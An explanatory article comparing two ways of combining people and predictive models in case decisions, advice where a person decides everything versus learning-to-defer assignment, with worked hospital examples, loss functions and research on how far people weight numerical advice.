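# How people use a model's advice when they keep the decision, compared with dividing cases between people and the model

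## Two ways to combine a person and a model

Hospitals, banks and courts use predictive models to help decide individual cases, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, a payment is fraudulent, or a defendant should get bail. They can combine a person and a model in two ways. In the *advice arrangement*, a person sees the model's output and makes the final decision on every case. In the *assignment arrangement*, a rule fixed in advance gives each case to either the person or the model, who then decides it alone. The same staff and model can produce different results under the two arrangements.

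England's National Health Service uses the advice arrangement for chest X-rays. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* describes software that acts as a "second pair of eyes" for radiologists. Half of the NHS trusts in England have it, and the government is spending £20 million to bring it to the others by 2029. At Kettering General Hospital, the tool analyses the scan and the radiology team then assesses whether it needs further investigation, according to NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early*. The radiologist therefore sees both the image and the model's finding, and makes the final decision. Ian Murray, the minister responsible, promised in *AI will never replace doctors* that trained clinicians would still make every diagnostic decision.

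A Danish study worked out what assignment would look like with a tool called ChestLink. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, ChestLink sorts X-rays into "high-confidence normal" and everything else. It writes the reports on the high-confidence normal ones without a radiologist, and the model's answer is final. Every other X-ray is a *deferred case*, which goes to a radiologist, who makes the final decision. In the pure form of assignment, the radiologist sees the image without the model's opinion.

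*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* estimated how much work this would save. Of 1,529 patients, 429 had normal X-rays, and the tool cleared 120 of those, which is 28% of the normal X-rays but only 7.8% of all the X-rays. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), while the radiologists' own clinical reports had caught 72.3%. Because the tool was set so cautiously, the other 309 normal X-rays would still have gone to a radiologist. Another hospital study, which the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) summarised in 2024, estimated that software could report more than 20% of all chest X-rays alone, but its lead researcher wanted a test on incoming patients before any wide use. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) moved towards such a test with a silent trial at several centres, in which the software ran on real cases but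 nobody acted on its output.

ChestLink's rule is a form of *selective automation*, in which the model decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced *learning to defer*, which goes further by training the model together with the rule that divides the cases.

The usual reason for dividing cases is that there are too many for people to decide. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, states its aim as automating part of a large stream of decisions rather than assisting with individual ones. In fraud detection, *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a stream of thousands of purchases a day, of which analysts have time to review perhaps 5%. Those analysts also see the model's score on the purchases they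 review, so the same workplace can use both arrangements. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studies a different mix in medicine, where the system withholds its prediction on some cases and the clinician still decides all of them. Some researchers call this "deferral" too, but the model never decides a case and only advises on some of them.

### Three performances

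Comparing the two arrangements requires three measurements on the same task: how often the *model alone* is right, how often the *unassisted person* is right, and how often the *assisted person* (the same person, shown the model's output) is right. Many studies report only the last two, which can show that the model helped the person but not whether the model would have done better alone.

*Complementarity* is the stricter standard: the person and the model together do better than either does alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) put it as the question whether the team is more accurate than either the AI or the human acting independently. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, write the condition in terms of loss, a number that measures how far decisions fall from the truth (for yes-or-no decisions, simply the share of errors):

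L(together) < min[ L(person), L(model) ]

The condition applies to both arrangements. When the model gives advice, "together" refers to the person's final answers after seeing that advice. When cases are divided, it refers to the model's answers on the cases assigned to it, combined with the person's answers on the rest.

Whether combining a person and a model appears to help depends on the standard of comparison. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the model's input. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the model alone. Results varied widely around both averages, as two of the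 pooled tasks, on birds and hotel reviews, illustrate. The table compares them with two medical tasks from a separate group of studies, which Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) reanalysed in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*

| Task | Model alone | Unassisted person | Assisted person | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
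| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Finding fractures on spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 88% | Campagner and colleagues |
| Classifying knee lesions on MRI scans | 80% | 76% | 77% | Campagner and colleagues |

The bird and hotel tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and a model of the same accuracy. With birds, people assisted by the model did better than either people or the model alone. With hotel reviews, the model raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they would have scored higher by copying it every time. The spinal and knee figures come from Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical data sets, in which doctors answered, saw the model's output and answered again. In three of the seven, the assisted doctors did better than either the doctors or the model alone.

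*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) classifies outcomes into three regimes by who performs best: the assisted person (complementarity), the model alone (automation), or the unassisted person (impairment). In the impairment regime, showing the person the model's output makes their performance worse.

### Calibrated predictions

A model often gives a probability along with its answer, or in place of one. A *calibrated prediction* is a stated probability that matches how often the event occurs. Among X-rays to which a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of disease, 70% show disease. Under assignment, a hospital that lets the model decide whenever its confidence exceeds 95% relies on calibration to keep errors below 5 in 100 of those cases. Under advice, the radiologist relies on calibration to judge how much weight to give the model's opinion relative to their own.

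Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that gives every patient the average rate of disease is perfectly calibrated but useless to the radiologist. Calibrated advice also doesn't always lead to the best decisions. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) reports an experiment with four tasks and 50 online participants per task. Participants who received a modified, uncalibrated version of the model's advice gave more accurate final answers than those who received the original advice. This suggests that people don't take a stated probability at face value.

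### An invented example with 100 cases

In an invented example, a hospital checks 100 X-rays for a disease. Sixty are sharp, and on these the model is right 95% of the time and the radiologist 80%. The other 40 are blurred, and on these the model is right 60% of the time and the radiologist 80%.

| Who decides | Right on 60 sharp images | Right on 40 blurred images | Right in all |
|---|---|---|---|
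| Model alone | 57 | 24 | 81 |
| Radiologist alone | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Best assignment: sharp to the model, blurred to the radiologist | 57 | 32 | 89 |
| Advice, with the model's answer adopted at random half the time | 52.5 | 28 | 80.5 |
| Advice, with the right answer recognised whenever either has it | 59.4 | 36.8 | 96.2 |

The model and the radiologist are almost equally good overall, but dividing the images between them gets eight more cases right than the better of the two would alone. The gain comes entirely from their being good at different images, and it depends on the assumption that the radiologist reads the 40 deferred images exactly as well as before.

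Now the hospital shows the radiologist the model's answer on all 100 images. A radiologist who adopts it at random half the time gets an average of 80.5 right, midway between the radiologist's score alone and the model's, and so slightly worse than the model alone. At the other extreme, a radiologist who always recognises which answer is right fails only where both are wrong. If their errors are independent within each group of images, both are wrong on 5% × 20% = 1% of the sharp images and 40% × 20% = 8% of the blurred ones. That makes 3.8 cases in all, leaving 96.2 correct.

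Advice therefore has the higher ceiling, and the reason lies in what each arrangement can use. The assignment rule knows only whether an image is sharp or blurred. It lets the model's three errors on the sharp images stand, although the radiologist would have caught most of them, and it lets the radiologist's eight errors on the blurred images stand as well. Someone who has both answers and the image in front of them can, in principle, sort these out one by one. (A rule that could foresee for each single image who would be right would also reach 96.2, but it would have to know this before the radiologist had looked.)

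The ceiling depends on the independence of errors, which Campagner and colleagues describe as an idealisation that may fail in many real deployments. If the radiologist also misses all three sharp images that the model misses, and the model also misses all eight blurred images that the radiologist misses, neither can correct the other, and perfect use of advice yields 57 + 32 = 89, the same as assignment. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) found that its assisted participants beat both the model and the unassisted person by only 3 to 4%, and attributed this to the small number of cases that just one of the two could get right. In the simulations in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022), as the person and the model shared more of their information, the benefit of combining them within a single case shrank, while the benefit of giving different cases to different deciders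 grew.

The ceiling can also be higher than 96.2. A radiologist may have *contextual information*, which is information about a case that the model lacks. An X-ray model works from the pixels, while the radiologist may have read the patient's records or spoken with the patient. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and a model that reports no cancer. If the radiologist sees which regions of the scan drove the model's answer and combines this with the patient's history, the radiologist may conclude that the tumour is benign, which neither had proposed. No assignment rule can produce such an answer, because it always uses either the person's answer or the model's unchanged. In the spinal X-ray data, the doctors and the model were both wrong at first in 14 readings, and the final answer was right in 10 of them. However, of 177 readings that both had right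 at first, 16 ended up wrong.

In the invented example, how near the radiologist comes to the ceiling depends on how they settle the 31.4 cases, on average, in which they and the model disagree. The model is right in 16.2 of these cases and the radiologist in 15.2. The radiologist has to settle just over half of the disagreements correctly (52%) to beat the model alone, and 24.2 of them (77%) to beat the best assignment.

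Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of the lower hurdle. Provided that the person never abandons an answer the model agrees with, complementarity occurs exactly when the model is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it, and the person's first answer is wrong in more than half of the cases where they switch to the model's. Orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays overruled the model 54 times and were right in 45. Radiologists reading knee scans overruled it 440 times and were right in 202, which is less than half. When the knee model was right and the radiologist's first answer was wrong, the radiologist switched in only 46 of 284 cases. Letting the radiologists decide every knee case gave lower accuracy than using the model alone. The spinal study had only seven doctors and the knee study used a simulated model, so neither is strong evidence about radiology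 in general.

Simple rules for settling disagreements do not reach the ceiling either. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) tested one on items where a worker's own answer differed from a language model's recommendation. The rule replaced the worker's final choice with whichever answer was more likely to be correct, given the worker's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on that question. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the adviser, the rule made the team almost as accurate as the model alone. With Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, the team was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers had been by themselves, presumably because the workers had noticed things that their stated confidence did not convey.

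Advice can produce better results than dividing cases, but an organisation gains from it only if its own staff settle enough of their disagreements with the model correctly. In the invented hospital, a radiologist who settled 70% of them correctly, well above chance, would still do worse than a rule that divided the images between radiologist and model by sharpness.

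## How learning to defer assigns cases, and what it assumes about people

The images in the invented hospital were easy to divide because the example specified who was better at which ones. A real hospital has to work this out from its records, and the simplest way is to consider only the model.

### Rejection by the model's confidence

A model's confidence in a case is usually the highest probability it gives to any possible answer. Under a scheme that C. K. Chow analysed in 1970, the model answers if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it *rejects* the case, meaning it gives no answer.

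*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes three ways to choose the threshold. An organisation can fix the error rate it will tolerate on the model's cases and let the model answer as many as that allows. It can instead fix the *coverage*, the share of cases the model must answer, and minimise the errors among them. Or it can decide how bad a rejection is compared with an error. If a rejection is 0.2 times as bad, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 20%.

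With that penalty for rejecting a case, the model in the invented hospital keeps the sharp images, where it is wrong 5% of the time, and rejects the blurred ones, where it is wrong 40% of the time. This is the best assignment, with 89 cases right, but only by luck, because the rule ignores the radiologist's ability. Suppose a colleague replaces the radiologist and is right on 90% of sharp images but only 55% of blurred ones. The rule still sends the same 40 blurred images to the colleague, and the total falls to 57 + 22 = 79, two fewer than the model alone would get.

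Madras and colleagues give a medical version of the problem. Some melanomas have no pigment, and a model may be bad at recognising them. Rejection by confidence would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. If the doctor knows an illness especially well, the model should hand the case over even when its confidence is fairly high.

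### A loss that includes the person's errors

Learning to defer puts the person's record into the quantity that training minimises. For each past case *i*, let yᵢ be the true answer, mᵢ the model's answer and hᵢ the person's answer. Let sᵢ be 1 if the rule defers the case and 0 if the model keeps it. Written as a plain sum, as Leitão and colleagues write it, the loss is:

L = Σᵢ [ (1 − sᵢ) · ℓ(yᵢ, mᵢ) + sᵢ · ℓ(yᵢ, hᵢ) + sᵢ · γ ]

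Here ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. In the simplest version, it is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. If the model keeps the case, only the first term, the model's loss, counts. If the rule defers the case, only the other two terms count. These are the person's loss and γ, a fixed penalty for each deferral that represents things like the radiologist's time. Setting γ at 0.05 means the hospital would accept one more error to save 20 readings.

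Madras and colleagues proved that rejection by confidence is a special case of learning to defer. If the person's loss is the same on every case, the second and third terms merge into one constant, which acts as a penalty for rejection. Rejection by confidence is therefore the right method for a person who is equally good at every case, and the more a person's performance varies between cases, the more there is to gain from modelling them.

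Their experiments used simulated decision-makers. One, which predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, was a second model with an extra piece of information. The researchers flipped 30% of its answers on younger defendants to imitate an inconsistent judge. Overall, this simulated judge was less accurate than the model that could defer to it. The trained system sent it more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones, and the best versions were more accurate than either model alone. A rule based only on the first model's score could not have divided the defendants this way, because it had no access to their ages.

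The loss adds up errors regardless of whose cases they occur in, so Madras and colleagues offer an optional penalty for gaps in error rates between groups. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that dividing cases between a model and an expert can widen such gaps. They had a model and a simulated expert flag offensive tweets, and compared how often each made the mistake of flagging inoffensive ones. This error rate was higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets, by 22.6 percentage points for the model and 3 for the expert. When a rule gave each tweet to whichever of the two was more likely to be right, the gap was 44.9 points.

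### The best rule

Suppose ℓ simply counts errors. Let p_model(x) be the chance that the model is right on a case that looks like x, and p_person(x) the chance that the person is right on it. Keeping the case has an expected loss of 1 − p_model(x), and deferring it has an expected loss of 1 − p_person(x) + γ. Deferral is better when the second number is smaller, which gives the rule:

defer when p_person(x) − p_model(x) > γ

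Mozannar and Sontag prove this for the case without a cost and note that a cost is easy to add. The "x" in the rule includes only the information available to the model. A radiologist who knows half the patients' histories might be right on 95% of those patients' blurred images and 65% of the other patients'. The rule treats this radiologist as having an 80% chance of being right on every blurred image, so contextual information affects the assignment only through the radiologist's average accuracy.

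In the invented hospital, the radiologist is 15 points worse than the model on sharp images and 20 points better on blurred ones. At γ = 0.05 the rule defers the blurred images, for a total loss of 13: three errors by the model, eight by the radiologist, and 40 × 0.05 = 2 for the radiologist's time. The loss would be 19 if the model decided everything and 25 if the radiologist did. If γ rises above 0.20, deferring no longer reduces the loss, and the rule leaves all 100 images to the model. If the radiologist has time for only 20 images, the hospital should send 20 of the blurred ones, and 85 of the 100 decisions will be right.

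The next table compares the two methods for three different radiologists, with no cost of deferral and with the same model throughout.

| Radiologist's accuracy on sharp and blurred images | Model alone | Radiologist alone | Rejection by confidence | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 81 | 80 | 89 | 89 |
| 90% and 55% | 81 | 76 | 79 | 81 |
| 99% and 70% | 81 | 87.4 | 85 | 87.4 |

The best rule never defers to the radiologist in the second row and always defers to the one in the third, even on sharp images where the model is 95% accurate. Rejection by confidence sends all three radiologists the same 40 images.

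### Deferral as an extra class

The rule is simple, but p_person(x) and p_model(x) are unknown, and it is hard to train a system to minimise the loss directly. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. A count of errors gives little guidance about which direction to take, because a small adjustment usually changes no decision and leaves the count the same, until one flips a decision and the count jumps.

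Mozannar and Sontag replace the count with a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that is easier to minimise. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the original loss. To build theirs, they treat deferral as one more class, so that an X-ray model chooses between "disease", "no disease" and "defer". The model gives each option *k* a score g_k(x), and a standard formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

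q_k(x) = exp(g_k(x)) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ(x))

For a case with true answer y and the person's answer h, the surrogate loss is:

L = −log q_y(x) − 1[h = y] · log q_defer(x)

The first term gets smaller as the model gives a larger share to the true answer. The factor 1[h = y] is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not, so a larger share for "defer" makes the second term smaller only on cases that the person got right. The shares must add up to 1, so a larger share for "defer" leaves less for the answers. At the minimum, each ordinary answer's share is its probability divided by 1 + p_person(x), and the share of "defer" is p_person(x) divided by the same number. The option with the largest share therefore has the largest probability of being right, and choosing it follows the best rule for when there is no cost.

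On a blurred image, the model's preferred answer might have a 60% chance of being right and the radiologist an 80% chance. The shares are then 0.6/1.8 = 0.33 for the preferred answer, 0.4/1.8 = 0.22 for the other answer and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for deferral. Deferral has the largest share, so the image goes to the radiologist. If the preferred answer has a 95% chance on a sharp image and the radiologist still has an 80% chance, the preferred answer's share is 0.95/1.8 = 0.53. This exceeds the 0.44 for deferral, so the model answers.

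The consistency guarantee applies when data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough to represent any rule. Mozannar and Sontag also tested the method on photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with an expert simulated by drawing from online workers' past answers. The expert was right on 95.2% of the photographs and the combined system on 96.3%. The model answered about half of them itself, with 99.2% accuracy. Another method, which trained the model and a predictor of the expert's errors separately and then compared their confidence, reached 95.1%.

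Training the model and the rule together should help most when the model is too simple to be good at everything, because it can specialize in the cases where the person is weak. In 200 artificial data sets built to test this, joint training beat the separate method by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only with a modified loss that did not train the model to answer the cases the expert got right. With the loss written above, the two methods performed equally well.

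Leitão and colleagues point out that a model specialised in its own cases is of no use as an adviser on the ones it defers, because it wasn't trained to be right about them. It also can't take over those cases when staff are away. So a hospital that trains a model to divide cases with its radiologists can't assume that the model's opinion is worth showing to them.

### The data the method needs

Each training record must contain the case, the correct answer and the person's answer. Many organisations lack the person's answer for most of their cases. A fraud team that reviews 5% of purchases, for example, has no human answers for the other 95%. Mozannar and Sontag suggest filling the gap by training a predictor of the person's errors on the cases that have answers. In their test on photographs, only 5,000 of 55,000 training images had human answers. Leitão and colleagues object that this works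 only if the reviewed cases resemble the rest. Fraud analysts review the purchases on which the model has least confidence, so their record on those is weak evidence of how they would do on ordinary purchases.

The correct answer can also be missing from the data. A company that declines a purchase never learns whether it was fraudulent. Medical records are sometimes more complete. In *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020) used data on patients with urinary tract infections. Laboratory tests showed which of several antibiotics would have worked for each patient, not just whether the doctor's choice did. The researchers could therefore compare a model's choice with the doctor's for the same patient, and train a version that left the decision to doctors where they typically did well.

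### How the method stands now

According to Ruggieri and Pugnana, later researchers have produced a series of consistent surrogate losses, as well as versions of learning to defer that handle several experts and versions that add a deferral rule to an existing model without retraining it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists further extensions to numerical predictions, to several tasks at once and to inputs that an adversary has tampered with.

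Research on the people who receive the deferred cases has grown much more slowly. Ruggieri and Pugnana knew of only one study of how a model that abstains or defers affects human decision-makers, and they called for more. By August 2026, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, in *Too Much of the Same*, still found only "a handful" of studies on the psychological side of learning to defer. The mathematics represents the person as a fixed function. Madras and colleagues describe the decision-maker as an unknown black box outside their control, though they acknowledge that a real decision can involve more interaction.

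### Five assumptions about people

Treating the person in this way involves five assumptions, and each one has a definite place in the loss.

1. The person answers deferred cases without the model's influence. In the loss, hᵢ depends on the case and on what the person knows about it. It does not depend on mᵢ, or on the fact that the model passed the case on.
2. The person's answer to one case does not depend on which other cases the rule defers. The loss is a sum with a separate entry for each case, and hᵢ stays the same whatever value s takes elsewhere.
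3. The person's past answers predict the answers they will give after deployment. The hᵢ come from old records, and training estimates p_person(x) from them.
4. The assignment is binding. Since sᵢ is either 0 or 1, exactly one decider's loss counts for each case, and neither decider can overrule the other.
5. The person's involvement matters only through the decision and a fixed cost. The terms ℓ(yᵢ, hᵢ) and γ are all that the loss records about it.

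Learning to defer requires binding assignment, because if the person has the last word, the model is only giving advice. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) studies advice to a person who has contextual information. The machine has to learn which way of advising leads this person to good decisions. In the worst case, the reward lost while learning grows with the square root of the number of candidate ways of advising. If the person and the machine had the same information and knew each other's possible strategies, the loss would grow only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. For 1,000 candidates, the two factors are about 32 and 2.6. Assignment avoids this learning problem because nobody has to interpret the model's answers.

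The best rule also assumes that the person's answers don't depend on which other cases the rule defers. This lets it decide each case by comparing two probabilities. If deferring one image changed the radiologist's accuracy on others, the hospital would have to compare whole sets of deferred images, and 100 images allow 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets. There is good reason to doubt this assumption, because the rule changes which cases the person sees. The radiologist in the example was 80% accurate on blurred images while reading a mixture, but sees only blurred images once the cases are divided.

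Pesenti and colleagues found a similar shift in three deferral methods that they trained on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. In a separate experiment with 226 people, the mix of deferred cases affected how accurately participants judged them. Pesenti and colleagues suggest rules that take this effect into account but do not build one.

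The harm this does depends on how much more accurate the person is than the model on the cases the person receives. If the radiologist's accuracy on blurred images drops from 80% to 70% after the division, the hospital gets 85 cases right instead of the expected 89, which is still better than the model's 81. The benefit disappears only if the radiologist's accuracy falls to the model's 60%. If the person's advantage were five points, a five-point drop would be enough to eliminate the benefit.

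Any rule learned from records needs the future to resemble the past to some extent, but the records can be updated as fraudsters change their methods and analysts learn or pick up new habits. Leitão and colleagues note that learning to defer makes updating difficult, because once the system is running, people no longer answer the cases the model keeps. An organisation could still send people a random sample of those cases, incurring γ for each. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* instead relaxes the need for the future to resemble the past by using uncertainty estimates to switch between deferral policies when conditions change.

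The fixed cost is the easiest simplification to remove. Mozannar and Sontag let the cost vary from case to case, and Ruggieri and Pugnana's version of the problem limits the share of cases that go to people. Neither fully deals with a team. Leitão and colleagues imagine an analyst who is better than everyone else on the team at judging every purchase. Existing methods would send this analyst every case, although the team would do better if the analyst took only the hardest ones. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) objects to the other half of the assumption, that an expert contributes only a prediction, and proposes a framework called *learning to ask* that removes this restriction.

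If the model stays fixed, learning to defer can drop the simplifying assumption that the model doesn't influence people's answers. The hospital could collect answers from radiologists who had seen the model's output and use those as hᵢ. The loss would keep its form, and p_person(x) would become the accuracy of the assisted person. Joint training rules this out, because every adjustment to the model changes the advice and makes the collected answers out of date. Some newer methods therefore predict how a person will respond to advice. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) also gives up binding assignment, so the person makes every decision and the rule chooses only what information to show them. If a hospital shows its radiologists the model's output on deferred cases but trains the rule on their unassisted answers, the error in p_person(x) depends on how far and in which direction the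 output moves those answers.

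## How far people move toward numerical advice

A model's influence on a person's answer is easiest to measure when the answer is a number, such as a price or the length of an operation. Psychologists have a standard experiment for this, the *judge-advisor system*, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The "judge" makes the decision, and the adviser can be another person, a group or an algorithm.

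### The judge-advisor experiment

The participant first estimates a quantity alone, for instance the distance between London and Rome. The researchers then show the participant an adviser's estimate and ask for a final one, sometimes with a payment for accuracy. From these three numbers they calculate the *weight of advice*, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the participant then moves:

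weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 1,000 km, sees advice of 1,400 km and settles on 1,120 km has moved 120 km of a possible 400, a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, 0.5 means moving halfway to it, and 1 means copying it.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 average advice weights from 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's when the adviser's description suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high-quality advice. This description was the only characteristic that independently predicted the overall weight. Participants' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. Psychologists call giving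 one's own estimate more weight than someone else's *egocentric discounting*.

The formula for this measure divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate, so cases of agreement drop out of the data. When the two numbers are close, small movements produce extreme values. If the advice is 10 km from the first estimate and the participant moves 20 km in that direction, the weight is 2. Researchers often reset values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0, which hides people who overshoot the advice or move away from it. The formula also can't handle yes-or-no recommendations, because people can't move partway from one answer to the other.

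A more serious fault is that the average may not describe anyone in the group. A group has an average weight of 0.37 if everyone moves 37% of the way, but also if 37% of people copy the advice and the rest ignore it. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) cites four experiments by Soll and Larrick in which participants picked either their own estimate or the advice in close to half of the cases and took the midpoint in about a fifth. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 conference abstract by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, reports on more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies participants declined the advice more often than they compromised. Full adoption was relatively rare.

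### The best weight

Whether 37% is too little depends on how accurate the adviser is. Suppose a hospital planner and a model both estimate how many minutes each operation will take. Their estimates are *unbiased*, meaning they are neither too high nor too low on average, but the planner's errors have a spread (standard deviation) of 20 minutes and the model's have a spread of 10.

If the planner gives the model's estimate a weight of *w*, the error in the final estimate is (1 − w) times the planner's error plus w times the model's error. The variance of this final error, which is its spread squared, is:

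V(w) = (1 − w)² σ_P² + w² σ_M² + 2w(1 − w) ρ σ_P σ_M

Here σ_P and σ_M are the two spreads, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and rises toward 1 the more closely they move together. As w increases, V falls and then rises, so the best weight is where the slope is zero:

−2(1 − w) σ_P² + 2w σ_M² + 2(1 − 2w) ρ σ_P σ_M = 0

Solving for w gives:

w* = (σ_P² − ρ σ_P σ_M) / (σ_P² + σ_M² − 2ρ σ_P σ_M)

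If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the formula simplifies to σ_P² / (σ_P² + σ_M²), the version Bednarik and Schultze derive. The planner's best weight is then 400/500 = 0.8, which leaves a variance of 0.2² × 400 + 0.8² × 100 = 80, or a spread of about 8.9 minutes. The table shows the spread at other weights.

| Weight the planner gives the model | Spread with independent errors | Spread with an error correlation of 0.5 |
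|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.37 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| 0.48 | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 1 (copies it) | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A planner who moves 37% of the way is much more accurate than before but less accurate than the model alone. To beat the model, the planner would have to move more than 60% of the way. With independent errors, this threshold is the difference between the two variances divided by their sum, here 300/500. Even the 48% that people give to highly rated advisers is below it. If the 37% is an average of planners who copy the model and planners who ignore it, the overall spread of errors is 17 minutes instead of 13.1, so the same average weight can produce quite different accuracy.

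The planner's and the model's errors are correlated if, for example, both rely on the same misleading records. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the model's estimate is (400 − 100)/(500 − 200) = 1, so the planner should copy the model because the planner's own estimate adds nothing useful. With a higher correlation, the best weight is greater than 1. If both tend to err in the same direction and the planner errs further, a planner's estimate above the model's is a sign that both are too high, and the planner should go below the model's number.

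Researchers often treat moving 50% of the way toward advice as the standard for using it well. That is correct when both people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, and by that standard 37% looks too low for an adviser who is just another participant. The 48% for good advisers is further from the best weight. It would suit an adviser slightly less accurate than oneself, so people move toward supposed experts about as far as they should move toward their equals. The 32% for poor advisers may be right or even too high, depending on how poor they are.

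The planner doesn't need to know the two spreads exactly. Bednarik and Schultze worked out the effect of misjudging the ratio between the two error variances. A planner who misjudges it threefold in their own favour gives the model a weight of 0.57. The resulting spread is 10.3 minutes, which is better than the 11.2 from settling halfway and only slightly worse than copying the model's estimate. The planner would have to misjudge the ratio almost sevenfold for the formula to produce a weight of 0.37.

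### What this means for assigning cases

For operations like these, the hospital should use the model's estimate unchanged unless it has evidence that its planner moves more than 60% of the way toward that estimate. Other operations may need a different arrangement. Suppose the operations above are the routine ones and make up a third of the total. The planner and the model are equally accurate on another third, and the planner is more accurate on the last third, which are unusual. Their errors are independent in all three groups.

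| Operations | Planner alone | Model alone | Planner moves 37% | Planner uses the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 20.0 | 10.0 | 13.1 | 8.9 |
| Evenly matched | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Unusual | 10.0 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 8.9 |

Moving 37% of the way toward the model's estimate is nearly ideal on the evenly matched operations. On the unusual ones, where the model is much less accurate than the planner, it is still slightly better than ignoring the model. It does worse than the model's own estimate only on the routine operations. The overall spread is 10.3 minutes if the hospital shows the planner the model's estimate every time, and 10 minutes if it gives each operation to whichever of the two is more accurate. The spread is lowest, at 9.1 minutes, if the hospital leaves the routine operations to the model and shows the planner the model's estimate on the rest.

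If their errors are independent, a person who moves 37% of the way toward the model's estimate will be more accurate than the model alone, as long as the spread of the person's own errors is less than about 1.5 times the model's. A hospital that knows how far its planner usually moves could therefore decide which cases to assign to the model and which to have it advise on. It could also collect the planner's estimate before showing the model's and combine the two with a formula. That would reduce the error on routine operations to 8.9 minutes, but the planner would have to take the time to estimate all of them and would lose the final say.

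These calculations treat the planner's weight as fixed, although a good planner would vary it. A planner who knows that a patient has scar tissue from earlier surgery should move less toward the advice of a model that wasn't given this fact. Such information can justify a low weight at work, but it can't explain why students discount advice when they guess the distance between two cities.

### Why people discount advice

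One explanation is that people can see their own reasons for an estimate but not the adviser's. In support, Bailey and colleagues cite studies in which people took more advice when they said they knew little about the subject or when the decision was hard. This support is weak, because people make less accurate estimates in those situations and should move further whatever their reasons. Bailey and colleagues also cite a dissenting paper by Trouche and colleagues (2018), who showed participants altered versions of their own first estimates alongside the advice. A person who sticks to an altered number can't be relying on the reasons that led to the original one.

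Overconfidence is a better-supported explanation. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 403 people to choose whose estimate of a US state's rank by number of departing airline passengers would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. People in the second group were also more confident in their own estimate than people in the first group were in the other participant's. They chose before seeing any facts about the state, so their preference for themselves could not have come from looking back on their reasons or defending a first estimate.

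In an experiment reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 206 participants forecast how well business students had done and chose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. Some earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. They were more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67 on a five-point scale) and less likely to choose the model than participants with stricter payment rules, although both groups had about the same confidence in the model.

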